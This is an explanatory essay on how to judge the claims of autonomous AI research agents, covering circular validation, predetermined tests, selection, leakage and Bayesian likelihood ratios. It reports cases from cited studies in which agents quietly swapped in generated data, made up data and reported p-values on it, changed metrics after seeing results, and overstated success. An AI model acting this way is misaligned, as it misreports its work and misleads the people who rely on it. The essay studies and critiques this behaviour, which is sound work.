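# Testing the claims of autonomous AI research agents: circular validation, predetermined outcomes and evaluations that can fail

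## Research agents, their claims, and tests that can fail

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several stages of research itself, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and writing up results. It combines a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with tools for searching the web, storing files, and writing and running code. It chooses its own next step instead of waiting for a person after every answer, as a chatbot does. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this ability to choose the next step as its criterion, though it also includes systems that handle only one stage.

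Automated research is older than language models. Two decades ago, the Robot Scientist programme automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation for yeast genetics, and its machines logged their hypotheses in a form that outsiders could audit. Newer systems have a broader scope. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, writes the manuscript and then reviews it. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, searched the medical literature for a drug to treat a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data.

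Companies cite such systems as evidence that AI is starting to automate research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that by October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure's meaning depends on what counted as a success, and a different test can give a very different result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had just published, and the best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains.

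### From the question to the report

Suppose someone asks an agent for a better way to tell from a sound recording whether a factory pump is about to fail. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 21 have at least one point where a person steps in, often to supply the topic. In this example, the person supplies the question and the agent does the rest. It reads about the subject and forms a hypothesis, a claim specific enough to turn out wrong. The hypothesis might be that failing pumps give off a faint high whine, and that a detector tuned to the whine will catch more of them than existing detectors do. For data, the agent downloads recordings or writes a program that generates artificial ones. In the experiment, it builds the detector and runs it and a rival on the recordings. In the analysis, it counts the hits and misses, which it then uses to write a report. Some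 systems add a last step in which the agent, or a second copy of the model, reviews the draft.

Machine-learning researchers divide their data into three parts. The program learns from the training data, and the researcher compares versions of it on the validation data. The researcher saves the test data for one final measurement, because a program adjusted to suit the test data will score better on them than on new data. The metric is the quantity being measured, such as accuracy (the share of recordings that the detector classifies correctly). The baseline is the rival method that the researcher compares the program with.

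A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as striking as the one observed. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined 308 research plans in which an AI system had picked its own test datasets from five levels of difficulty. The choices were slightly uneven, with a p-value of 0.31. A system with no preference would produce at least that much unevenness 31% of the time, so the unevenness gives little reason to suspect a preference.

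In the pump project, the agent controls almost everything after the question, and at several stages it produces both the result and the evidence for it. If the agent generates the recordings, it decides what a failing pump sounds like and then whether its detector recognises one. It also builds the baseline, and a carelessly built baseline makes its own method look good. It picks the metric, possibly after seeing the scores, and decides which runs to report. Luo and colleagues found that two open-source systems sometimes replaced the data they were given with data they had generated, or with a fraction of the original, and did not disclose this in the finished papers.

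A review at the end adds less protection than one might hope. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on auditing research agents, points out that the reviewing agent often works from the same evidence as the writing agent. It can catch a contradiction between two paragraphs, but it will probably miss an experiment that never tested the hypothesis. Measurements from outside would help more, and they are rare. Ding and colleagues classed nine systems as feeding their results back into the choice of the next step. In only one, the materials-research platform CAMEO, did a physical measurement drive that choice, and CAMEO predates language-model agents. (The classification is rough: a second coder, working from abstracts, agreed with the first on levels of autonomy only half the time.)

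Human scientists also choose their own data, baselines and metrics, and they have long committed every fault described below. But they usually have colleagues who question an odd baseline, and they need a long time to run an experiment forty different ways. An agent can run that many versions quickly and unsupervised. Luo and colleagues cite this speed as their reason for expecting selective reporting to be a bigger risk with AI systems than with people.

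### Finished, true and new

People often confuse three claims that an agent's report can prompt: that the agent finished the work, that its finding is true, and that the finding is new.

The claim that an agent finished its project is the easiest to establish, since anyone can see whether the code runs and the paper exists, but it also implies the least. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the two papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both.

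A finding can also be true but already known. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 agent runs on 100 research tasks. One agent it describes had to find out whether the boundaries between crystal grains in a material help to separate electric charges. The agent wrote a formula comparing charges pulled by an electric field with charges that merely diffuse, ran it for 900 simulated cases, and reported that the field did better in 672. The underlying principle, that a strong enough field outpaces diffusion, is standard textbook physics. The 900 cases added no support for it because the outcome followed from the agent's own formula.

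Showing that a finding is novel requires comparing it with the existing literature, which few developers report doing. Of the 24 systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 20 have published code, but only nine have a described method for checking novelty. The exact share is uncertain because the second coder agreed with the first on this item in 60% of a small sample, but the gap between 20 and nine is wide.

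Acceptance by peer reviewers does not settle all three claims. Clune reports that a manuscript by The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, and that the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. This is decent evidence that the system can finish a paper that reviewers find presentable, but weak evidence that the finding is true, since most papers are accepted and reviewers do not usually repeat the experiments.

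### The requirement that a test be able to fail

A woman tries a newly cut spare key on her front door, and the door opens. If the door was locked, she has learned that the key works, because a bad key would not have opened it. If the door was already unlocked, she has learned nothing about the key, because the door would have opened with a bad key or no key.

The two situations differ in their false-pass probability, the probability that a test reports success although the claim is false. For the unlocked door it is 1. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Statisticians use a closely related idea, the likelihood ratio, which compares how often true and false claims pass. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) traces the demand for severe tests back four centuries to Francis Bacon, who wanted investigators to draw up a "table of absence" by looking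 where a property ought to be missing and checking that it is. In the key example, this means pushing the door before using the key.

Suppose the agent in the pump project generates 1,000 test recordings in which failing pumps are ten times as loud as healthy ones. Its detector classifies 998 correctly and the baseline 995, so the agent reports that its detector is 99.8% accurate and outperforms the baseline. Almost any method would have reached that accuracy on these recordings, including a loudness meter that ignores the whine. The false-pass probability is therefore close to 1 for the claim that the whine distinguishes failing pumps from healthy ones. The detector also beat the baseline by only three recordings. If the two were equally good and made this few errors, independently of each other, the agent's detector would still come out ahead a little over four times in ten by chance.

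A broken baseline has the same effect as an easy task. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that compared a simple model with a neural network at forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems. The data were real and the arithmetic was correct, and the simple model won by 22.4%, but the neural network had failed to train. It explained under 8% of the variation in demand, while the agent had noted that more than 60% was typical, so any working model would have beaten it. The agent wrote in its review section that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with it.

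An agent can also make the reverse mistake and reject a good idea because its test could not have shown that the idea works. One agent in the collection of Fei and colleagues tested whether a model predicts better when it combines text with another kind of data. It generated a dataset in which the text could contribute only a small, capped amount, found that combining brought no benefit, and declared the idea refuted, although its own review had raised the possibility that no model could have passed. Another agent tried out a method for robots that pick parts out of bins, which had a published success rate of 82 to 91%. It shrank the images from 4056 × 3040 pixels to 64 × 64, trained for 12 rounds where the original researchers had used 139, got 0% success, and concluded that the hypothesis was false.

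A useful test must accept true claims as well as reject false ones, and its designer can check for both in advance. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper on a research agent for open mathematical and similar problems, describes such a check. A fixed program first runs the scoring code on a starting solution and on at least four cases with known outcomes. The scoring code must give the valid cases their known values and either reject the invalid ones or score them no higher than the starting solution. The scale must also extend past the best known result, so that a new record would show up. An agent writes both the scoring code and the cases, which is presumably why an adversarial audit follows.

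### Five ways in which a test loses its force

The pump project can go wrong in five ways that are worth keeping apart, because each calls for a different repair.

A task is predetermined if success is certain or nearly certain whatever the agent does or whatever is true. The recordings with the very loud failing pumps are an example, and a harder task would fix the problem. A task can also be predetermined without artificial data. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that set out to show that research combining three particular technologies was still an emerging field. It would give up the claim only if, among other things, more than half of the papers in its collection already combined all three. The share was about 0.67%, and the agent's narrow search terms had made anything near half impossible.

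Circular validation means checking a claim with data, a metric or a judge that already depends on the claim. For example, an agent might have the real pump recordings but no record of which pumps later failed. It labels every recording that contains a whine as "failing" and then measures how well its whine detector matches those labels. The match will be close to perfect even if the whine has nothing to do with failure. Harder recordings would not help, because the problem is in the labels, and only an independent record of which pumps broke down can fix it. Fei and colleagues group circular validation with shortcuts in a single category, which they found in 69% of the runs.

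A shortcut is a way to get a good score or a convincing report without answering the research question. This time the labels come from the maintenance log and are correct, but the engineers happened to record the failing pumps with a different microphone, and the detector picks up that microphone's hum. Testing the detector on recordings from another factory would expose the shortcut, because it scores well in this factory but will be useless in the next one.

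Selection means trying several analyses and reporting the one that came out best. Suppose the agent runs forty versions of its detector on the test recordings and reports only the best result. Each of the forty measurements may be accurate, but the reader will be misled if they assume that only one version was tried. To avoid this mistake, the reader needs to know how many versions the agent tried, or to see the best one tested again on new recordings.

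Leakage means that information about the correct answer reaches the agent or its analysis when it should not. For example, if copies of some test recordings have slipped into the training data, the detector has in effect memorised them. Leakage can produce a false success in a single honest attempt, whereas selection depends on making repeated attempts and reporting only the best. Kamitani and Shirakawa compare selection to going fishing dozens of times and showing only the largest catch, and leakage to stocking the pond beforehand.

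A single case can involve both a shortcut and leakage. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, but he was reacting to unconscious movements by the questioner. This was a shortcut because he could tap correctly without doing arithmetic, and it was also leakage because the questioner's movements revealed the answer. Using a questioner who does not know the answer removes both problems.

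## How much a successful result proves

All five faults raise the false-pass probability, some slightly and some all the way to 1. Readers can use Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much such a rise weakens a successful result as evidence.

### From Bayes's theorem to the likelihood ratio

Let T stand for "the claim is true", ¬T for "the claim is false" and C for "the test gives a convincing result". P(T) is the probability of T before the test, and P(T | C) is its probability once the convincing result is in. Bayes's theorem gives one equation for each possibility:

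P(T | C) = P(C | T) × P(T) / P(C)

P(¬T | C) = P(C | ¬T) × P(¬T) / P(C)

P(C), the overall chance of a convincing result, is hard to estimate, but it cancels when one equation is divided by the other:

P(T | C) / P(¬T | C) = [P(T) / P(¬T)] × [P(C | T) / P(C | ¬T)]

The odds on the claim after a successful test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(C | T) / P(C | ¬T). The denominator is the false-pass probability.

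In the running example of Kamitani and Shirakawa, a true claim has a 90% chance of passing a single analysis and a false claim has a 2% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 45. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. About 90 true claims and 18 false ones pass, so a claim that passes has an 83% chance of being true. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 45 gives the same result, odds of 5 to 1. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were true, a claim that passes would have a 31% chance of being true. It is more useful to debate the likelihood ratio than the share of claims that are true, because readers who disagree about that share can still agree on the ratio.

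The false-pass probability usually determines how large the ratio is. The top number cannot exceed 1, so even if every true claim passed the test, the ratio would rise only from 45 to 50. Cutting the false-pass probability from 2% to 1% would double it to 90. Kamitani and Shirakawa give an example from their own field, in which programs reconstruct what a person was looking at from recordings of brain activity. Suppose a reconstruction passes if it looks realistic. Perhaps 95% of genuine reconstructions pass, but so do 90% of spurious ones, because an image generator produces realistic pictures whatever the brain signal contains. The ratio is then 1.06. If the same reconstructions are instead tested on whether they identify the true picture among 100 candidates, a genuine one might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90.

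The pass rate of true claims, the top number in the ratio, matters when a test is so insensitive that true claims often fail it, as with the bin-picking agent that shrank its images. Kamitani and Shirakawa concede that such tests are common in psychology and neuroscience, and that harder tests tend to lower both numbers. If a harder test cut the false-pass probability from 2% to 1% but also cut the pass rate of true claims from 90% to 30%, the ratio would fall from 45 to 30.

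### What selection and leakage do to the ratio

The 2% applies to a single analysis. If an agent runs several and reports the best, a false claim gets caught only if every analysis goes against it. Kamitani and Shirakawa's formula combines this effect with leakage:

P(C | ¬T) ≈ 1 − (1 − γ_λ)^m, where γ_λ = (1 − λ)γ + λr

- γ is the probability that one analysis without leakage gives a convincing result although the claim is false.
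- m is the effective number of independent analyses from which the agent picks the best.
- λ is the degree of leakage, from 0 (none) to 1.
- r is the probability that an analysis with leakage gives a convincing result although the claim is false. The formula is meant for cases in which r is larger than γ.
- γ_λ is the false-pass probability of one analysis with leakage included.

Without leakage, γ_λ equals γ. Each analysis of a false claim then has a 98% chance of coming out negative, and the chance that 20 independent analyses all do so is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. The false-pass probability is therefore about 0.33, and the likelihood ratio drops from 45 to 2.7. Among the 1,000 claims, roughly 300 false ones now pass alongside the 90 true ones, so a passing claim has a 23% chance of being true. With 35 analyses, a false claim is more likely to pass than to fail. The reported analysis may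 look the same as if the agent had run no others.

This calculation slightly understates the ratio, because it holds the pass rate of true claims at 90%, although 20 attempts would raise that rate too. Even if every true claim passed, the ratio would be only 3.0.

With a small leak (λ = 0.1 and r = 0.9), γ_λ for one analysis is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.108.

| Analyses | Leakage | False-pass probability | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
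|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.02 | 45 | 83% |
| 20 | none | 0.33 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 1 | λ = 0.1, r = 0.9 | 0.11 | 8.3 | 48% |
| 20 | λ = 0.1, r = 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 10% |

With either fault, a convincing result should not change the reader's confidence in the claim, but the two faults need different corrections. A reader who knows that the agent ran 20 analyses can require a stricter result from each, with a false-pass probability of about 0.001 instead of 0.02, which brings the overall probability of a false pass back to 2%. A stricter threshold does not correct for leakage, because a detector that has memorised the test recordings will pass that too. The detector has to be tested on data the agent has never had access to.

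Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed how easily an agent can find an analysis that supports the conclusion it was assigned. They gave two agents the same American health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no correlation. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, but they could vary whom to include, what to adjust for and how to score depression. The first agent reported an association with a p-value of 0.0006, and the second reported a p-value of 0.855.

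The two findings conflict less than those p-values suggest, partly because the agents reported them in different units. In the same units, one agent estimated that the depression score fell by 0.045 points for each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood. The other estimated a rise of 0.005 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had chosen an analysis too imprecise to detect so small an effect. Still, two readers who each saw a different report would probably have drawn opposite conclusions. The p-value of 0.0006 describes one analysis and is little guide to how often an agent with those instructions would find an association in data that contained none.

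### Why polishing adds nothing

Many agents go on to redraw the figures, rewrite the text and grade the draft. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that none of this adds evidence. They picture research as a chain: the state of the world shapes the data, the data shape the report, and the report shapes the verdict on whether the claim looks convincing. Information theory has a measure for how much one link reveals about another, called mutual information and written I. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A theorem known as the data-processing inequality implies that this amount cannot grow along the chain:

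I(T; data) ≥ I(T; report) ≥ I(T; verdict)

If the pump recordings contain no trace of whether the whine comes before a failure, no amount of rewriting will put one there.

The argument assumes that, apart from chance, the report depends only on the data and the verdict depends only on the report. Leakage can violate either assumption by letting in information about the answer from another source. A judge with a reference answer or a fresh measurement violates the second, and the verdict can then add real evidence.

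The assumption about the verdict is doubtful for a language model, because the model also uses what it learned in training. A model grading a physics report may reject an impossible conclusion because of a textbook in its training data. So the theorem shows less about self-grading than it first appears to. Kamitani and Shirakawa also object that a judge that shares the writer's assumptions and blind spots will tend to accept what the writer found plausible, and this objection is stronger here.

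The inequality also sets only an upper limit. A reviewing agent that detects a misread column can bring the verdict closer to what the data support, so self-review can be worth doing. It prevents information from being lost, but it cannot replace another measurement.

### Risky predictions and severe tests

In Vienna in 1919, the philosopher Karl Popper was thinking about successes that come too easily. In his lecture *Science* (1957), he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case easily, though he had not seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed this experience was now thousand-and-one-fold.

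Popper complained that Adler's psychological theory could explain any behaviour. Under that theory, a man who drowns a child is proving that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who risks his life to save the child is proving that he dares to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, and photographs taken during the eclipse of 1919 might have shown no bending. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would refute it. He also argued that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people would have expected to fail without the theory. He adds in a footnote that older physics could account for about half of the predicted bending if light behaves like a stream of projectiles, so much of the eclipse test's value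 as evidence came from the size of the shift.

A falsifiable claim can still get an easy test, as with the agent whose narrow search terms protected its claim about an emerging field. Popper would not have called this a genuine test because he required a real attempt to refute the theory, but he gave no good way to measure how demanding an attempt was.

Under the minimal requirement that the philosopher Deborah Mayo sets out in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), a result is "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim and could hardly have found its flaws. Her full requirement is that the data agree with the hypothesis and that the hypothesis would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. She applies this to the whole procedure, including the choice of which data to keep.

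One of her examples is a model from Duke University that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would help a cancer patient. More than 100 patients signed up for trials based on it. A student had warned that, when checking the model, the developers removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted it best. When two outside researchers, Baggerly and Coombes, applied the same methods but kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance.

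Mayo distinguishes how severely a claim has been tested from how probable it is. Well before about 2012, physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed, but they did not regard its existence as well tested until then. Popper went further and denied that evidence could make a theory probable at all. Neither would accept "83% likely to be true" as a measure of how well an agent had tested its claim.

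A high likelihood ratio does not guarantee a severe test either. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), a chapter of Mayo's book, discusses an example from the statistician Richard Royall. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. A deck of 52 aces of diamonds would always produce that card, and a normal deck would produce it one time in 52, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the trick deck is 52, higher than the 45 in the earlier example. But any other card would have favoured a deck made up entirely of that card by the same factor. A person who picks the hypothesis after seeing the card will always find "strong evidence" against a normal deck, even when the deck is normal, so the procedure's false-pass probability is 1.

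Royall accepts the ratio of 52 and thinks the problem is confusing evidence with belief. In his view, anyone who finds the trick deck absurd should have given it a low probability from the start. The arithmetic partly supports him. If a reader starts with a 1% probability that the deck is a trick deck, spread evenly over the 52 possible kinds, drawing the ace of diamonds makes one kind 52 times more probable relative to a normal deck. But it also rules out the other 51 kinds, so the total probability of a trick deck stays at 1%.

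Kamitani and Shirakawa apply the same reasoning to research. If the best of 20 analyses looked convincing, calculating the ratio as though it were the only one planned gives the wrong result. They therefore want researchers to report the number of analyses along with the ratio. Royall and Mayo disagree about whether results that could have occurred, but didn't, are relevant to the evidence. But a reader applying either approach to an agent's report needs to know which other hypotheses and analyses were available to the agent.

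*Tour Guide Mementos* (2018), a short summary of the chapter, says that keeping the rate of false alarms low is necessary but not sufficient for severity. Mayo's reason is that a genuine statistical effect may not support the research claim that someone attaches to it. Fa and Culjak discuss an example from POPPER, a system in which agents design a series of tests intended to refute a hypothesis. POPPER combines the results in a way that limits false alarms across the whole series, but this guarantee does not cover the step from a statistical association to a biological conclusion. Its developers describe a false positive in which a significant association between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell led to an unwarranted conclusion about gene regulation.

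### Can the data that suggested a hypothesis also support it?

Agents often look through a dataset, notice a pattern and cite the same dataset as evidence for it. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether this is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls a fact accommodated if someone built the theory to fit it. In one common usage it describes, a fact is predicted if it played no part in building the theory.

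Patrick Maher's coin example is a strong argument for giving more weight to successful predictions than to theories fitted to known results. One person watches 99 tosses that follow no apparent pattern, then lists them and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down the same 100 outcomes before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second forecaster far more about the last toss, even though both hold the same theory and have the same 99 tosses as evidence for it. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2^99, so the second forecaster almost certainly has a method that works.

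Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give another reason, the risk of overfitting. Data contain random errors, and a theory built to fit the data may fit the errors too, which makes it do worse on new data. A theory built without those data cannot have been fitted to their errors.

John Maynard Keynes, by contrast, held that when a hypothesis was proposed makes no difference to how well the evidence supports it. He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds, and that those grounds provide the extra support. Colin Howson's urn example is hard to rebut. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, finds that 30% are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws suggested the hypothesis, and they also support it very well. Marc Lange showed that Maher's example depends on the sequence of tosses being disorderly.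 If the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, the person who merely watched them seems about as trustworthy on the next toss as the person who predicted them.

Mayo's answer seems the most useful for judging agents. Saying that a hypothesis built from data was bound to fit "no matter what" can mean that it would fit whatever the data were, or that it would fit whether or not it was true. If a teacher calculates the average of her students' test scores, the result is bound to fit only in the first sense. A wrong average would disagree with the scores, so using them both to produce the average and to check it is harmless.

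Using the same data to find and test a hypothesis is harmful in a study that compares many infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and then reports the strongest correlations. Some correlations would appear even if no experience affected any trait. The agent in the pump project can safely use its recordings to measure how loud the whine is in those recordings. But if it checks 200 features of the sound at the 5% level, it should expect about ten to appear to distinguish failing pumps by chance, even if none is related to failure. It needs new recordings to find out whether the whine is one of these chance results.

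John Worrall's distinction between evidence for a theory and evidence for a value calculated within it helps with the cases in between. Physicists can use the bright and dark fringes from a sodium lamp to calculate the light's wavelength. The fringes support that wavelength only if light is a wave, which needs evidence of its own. Similarly, an agent that uses its recordings to choose the best threshold for its whine detector has evidence for the threshold if the whine matters, but the tuning is not evidence that the whine matters. Worrall's *Prediction and accommodation revisited* denies that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argues that Maher's account is a less satisfactory version of Worrall's own.

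Writing down a hypothesis in advance is not a complete safeguard because, as Mayo points out, a researcher with a fixed hypothesis has as much room for bias in interpreting and selecting results as one who starts from the data. But she does not think that every decision made after seeing the data is suspect. One set of photographs from the 1919 eclipse appeared to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends this decision because the photographs themselves gave good evidence of the fault, although the philosopher Robert Hudson has questioned whether that evidence was strong enough. An agent that discards a run that contradicts its hypothesis should have to show that the run had a comparable fault.

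### Independence and the measurement of false passes

The figure of 0.33 for 20 analyses assumes that their results are independent when the claim is false, but 20 versions of one detector tested on the same recordings will not be independent. If they always agree, the false-pass probability remains 0.02, as it is for one analysis. If their false passes never coincide, it reaches 0.40 (20 × 0.02). The likelihood ratio could therefore be anywhere from 2.25 to 45. It could be lower still if the agent studies each result and designs the next analysis around a chance pattern, because later attempts would then have a false-pass probability above 0.02.

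Kamitani and Shirakawa admit that there is no unique way to count the effective number of analyses. They present the formula as a way to understand how false evidence gets in, and recommend that researchers publish a record of the analyses they ran and treat any count as a lower bound. The worked numbers above are best read as illustrations rather than precise estimates.

Repeated successes are also weaker evidence when they aren't independent. In a simple model, n measurements with pairwise correlation ρ provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 successes are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and 1,000 to just under ten. The model assumes normally distributed measurements of one shared quantity, so it gives only a rough idea of how much to discount a long list of successes from the same agent.

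For an open-ended question, no one can calculate the false-pass probability in advance. The most direct way to estimate it is to run the agent's entire procedure, including its selection of results, on data that contain no effect, and count how often it still reports a convincing result. If 20 independent runs produce no false passes, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 runs with no false passes.

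Evaluators must also decide what "the claim is false" means. The whine hypothesis could be false because failing pumps sound like healthy ones, or because the engineers used a different microphone for the failing pumps. An evaluator might shuffle the labels "failing" and "healthy" at random and check that the detector stops working. This is a good control for the first possibility, but it also breaks the link between the labels and the microphone. A detector that relies entirely on the microphone's hum would fail on the shuffled data, just as one that relies on the pumps' sound would, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that false successes are rare. To detect the problem, the evaluator would need recordings of healthy pumps made with the microphone used for the failing ones.

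A false-pass probability therefore always applies to a particular way of being wrong, and Kamitani and Shirakawa ask researchers to state which one they measured and how demanding the setting was. For the pump detector, new recordings of the same machines would be the easiest setting, new machines would be harder, and a new factory would be the hardest.

For some claims, a clean control may not exist. If an agent proposes an explanation for a country's slow economic growth, no one can rerun the country's history without the proposed cause. When removing the effect would also change the features that make a result convincing, Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest combining several imperfect controls, though they accept that even this may be impossible in some fields. In formal mathematics, by contrast, a sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof of the statement it receives, so the false-pass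 probability for that statement is zero. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

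## Circular validation in the records of agents' runs

Outside formal mathematics, someone has to build the test for a claim, and often the agent that made the claim builds it. Suppose the agent in the pump project cannot find recordings of failing pumps and writes a simulator instead. For each simulated recording, it draws one number for the strength of the high whine and one for the strength of the low rumble. In healthy pumps, both numbers vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's hypothesis is that failing pumps whine, so it makes the whine in failing pumps vary around 3 and leaves the rumble unchanged. It then compares its own detector, which reports a failure whenever the whine exceeds 1.5, with an existing detector that uses the rumble. On equal numbers of failing and healthy pumps, the whine detector is right about 93% of the time and the rumble detector about 50%,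 no better than chance.

The whine detector was bound to win because the agent chose how much the simulated pumps differed. If the two kinds of pump differ by d in their average whine and the threshold is halfway between them, the expected accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The agent set d to 3, which gives Φ(1.5), or 0.933, without using any fact about real pumps. The result would be the same if real failing pumps were silent, so the false-pass probability is close to 1. Simulating more recordings would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.933.

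The test could have counted against the detector if it had used recordings of real pumps, with maintenance records showing which ones later failed. If failing pumps do not whine, d is 0 in those recordings and the accuracy falls to 50%. Setting d to 0 in the simulator would also lower the accuracy to 50%, but that only checks the code.

The simulation does support a narrower claim about how faint a whine the detector could pick up, if failing pumps whine at all. With d = 0.5, for example, the detector would be right about 60% of the time. Statisticians often plant an effect in artificial data to check that a method can find it. The check becomes circular only when someone concludes from it that the effect exists outside the simulation.

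### Data with the answer written in

Several of the 800 runs in AutoResearchEval closely resemble the pump example. To build the collection, Fei and colleagues took open questions from published papers, withheld the papers' findings, and gave each question to eight agents, each a different pairing of a language model with the software that operates it. They kept the agents' code, data and logs as well as the final reports.

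One agent compared private aggregators with cooperatives as ways of including farmers in a market. It simulated 400 farmers over 12 seasons, repeated the simulation 60 times, used real cost figures from Punjab and ran significance tests. But it had set payment reliability at 0.72 for private aggregators and 0.9 for cooperatives, and contract stability at 0.35 and 0.75 respectively. The gap it found followed from those four numbers. The agent admitted in its own review that it had not shown that real aggregators and cooperatives differ.

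A robustness check does not validate a result if it only varies the same invented numbers. Another agent ranked the barriers that keep small firms from adopting new technology, using weights it had chosen itself. Lack of skills came first because the agent had given it the largest weight. The agent then varied the weights by up to 40% up or down and found that lack of skills still came first in 68% of trials. That figure reflects how far apart the chosen weights were. Finding out whether the weights were right would have required a survey of firms.

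An agent that controls the simulator can also produce a failure. One agent generated signals containing slips and tested whether models could detect them. In its first version, the slips had an amplitude of 0.4 to 1.2 and the models reached 100% accuracy. In a later version, the amplitude was about 0.15, no model exceeded 85%, and the agent declared the hypothesis refuted. It had considered and dismissed the possibility that its data were harder than real data.

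Circular validation is harder to spot when the result matches a published one. In one run, the agent generated each class of signal from a mathematical curve, then "idealised" the signals by fitting the same kind of curve to them, which recovered the numbers that defined the classes. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, exactly the gain in the original paper, and the agent took the match as confirmation. The run is not evidence that the original researchers were right about their signals, though they may well have been.

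Agents sometimes fill in missing observations without building a simulator. One agent combining several studies of weight gain could not read one study's tables because they were images. It made up group averages from fragments of text and an assumed baseline, then reported effect sizes with p-values, one of which was 0.047. The agent openly called this step "reconstruction" in its code, but it still calculated the p-values as if the invented numbers were measurements.

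Lack of data is sometimes a real obstacle, and a disclosed simulation is better than the undisclosed synthetic data that Luo and colleagues found in two open-source systems. But Fei and colleagues warn about agents that don't look for a dataset and then say they simulated because no data was available.

### A metric that follows the result

Even with sound data, an agent can choose a measure that makes its claim come out true. One agent in AutoResearchEval compared two programs for detecting objects in images, using a standard score from 0 to 1. A usable detector would score well above 0.5. The baseline scored 0.015 and the agent's version 0.150, so neither worked. The agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement and wrote that the relative comparison was "the robust finding".

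Another agent simulated ways of dividing archive work between people and AI systems, and the first results contradicted its hypothesis. The agent then decided that its metric was flawed because it rewarded leaving everything to the AI, which was 8.5 times faster, and wrote a new simulation with a new metric. The run ended before it delivered any result. The objection to the first metric may have been correct, but the agent raised it after seeing the results and might never have raised it if they had supported the hypothesis.

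An obvious remedy is to set the criterion before the experiment. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system in which agents first agree on a contract listing the files an experiment must produce and, in some cases, the range its results must fall in. After the experiment, a program looks up the run in MLflow, a tool for logging machine-learning experiments. The program releases the claim only if the run finished, the files exist and any required results are within range.

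This should stop an agent from reporting an experiment that it never ran, but it would not have stopped any of the simulations above, which could all have left complete records. The agents could also widen the agreed range to fit a result, because the system sends the contract back for "refinement" when a result falls outside that range. Revising a contract before the experiment is harmless by comparison. In one task, the agents dropped three of eight promised metrics because the code did not record them.

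Chen tested three versions of the system, all using the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same eight small computing tasks. One version had instructions to reflect on and criticise its own work, but no outside check. It claimed success on all eight tasks. Chen could verify none of these successes and reports a hallucination rate of 100%.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. "Verified" meant that the MLflow record contained the required evidence, but the unchecked version did not have to log anything there, so its claims could fail the check even if it had done the work. Eight claims lacked the required evidence, but the result does not show how many were false. Chen could have found out by requiring every version to log its work, or by examining the files that the unchecked version left behind.

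The full system's hallucination rate of 0% has the opposite problem. The system marks a task as verified only if it passes the MLflow check, and Chen then measured hallucinations by repeating essentially the same check, so the rate had to be zero unless a record was lost or altered. Chen argues that one run per task is enough because the outcome is deterministic, but if the outcome follows from the design, the experiment adds little to a description of that design.

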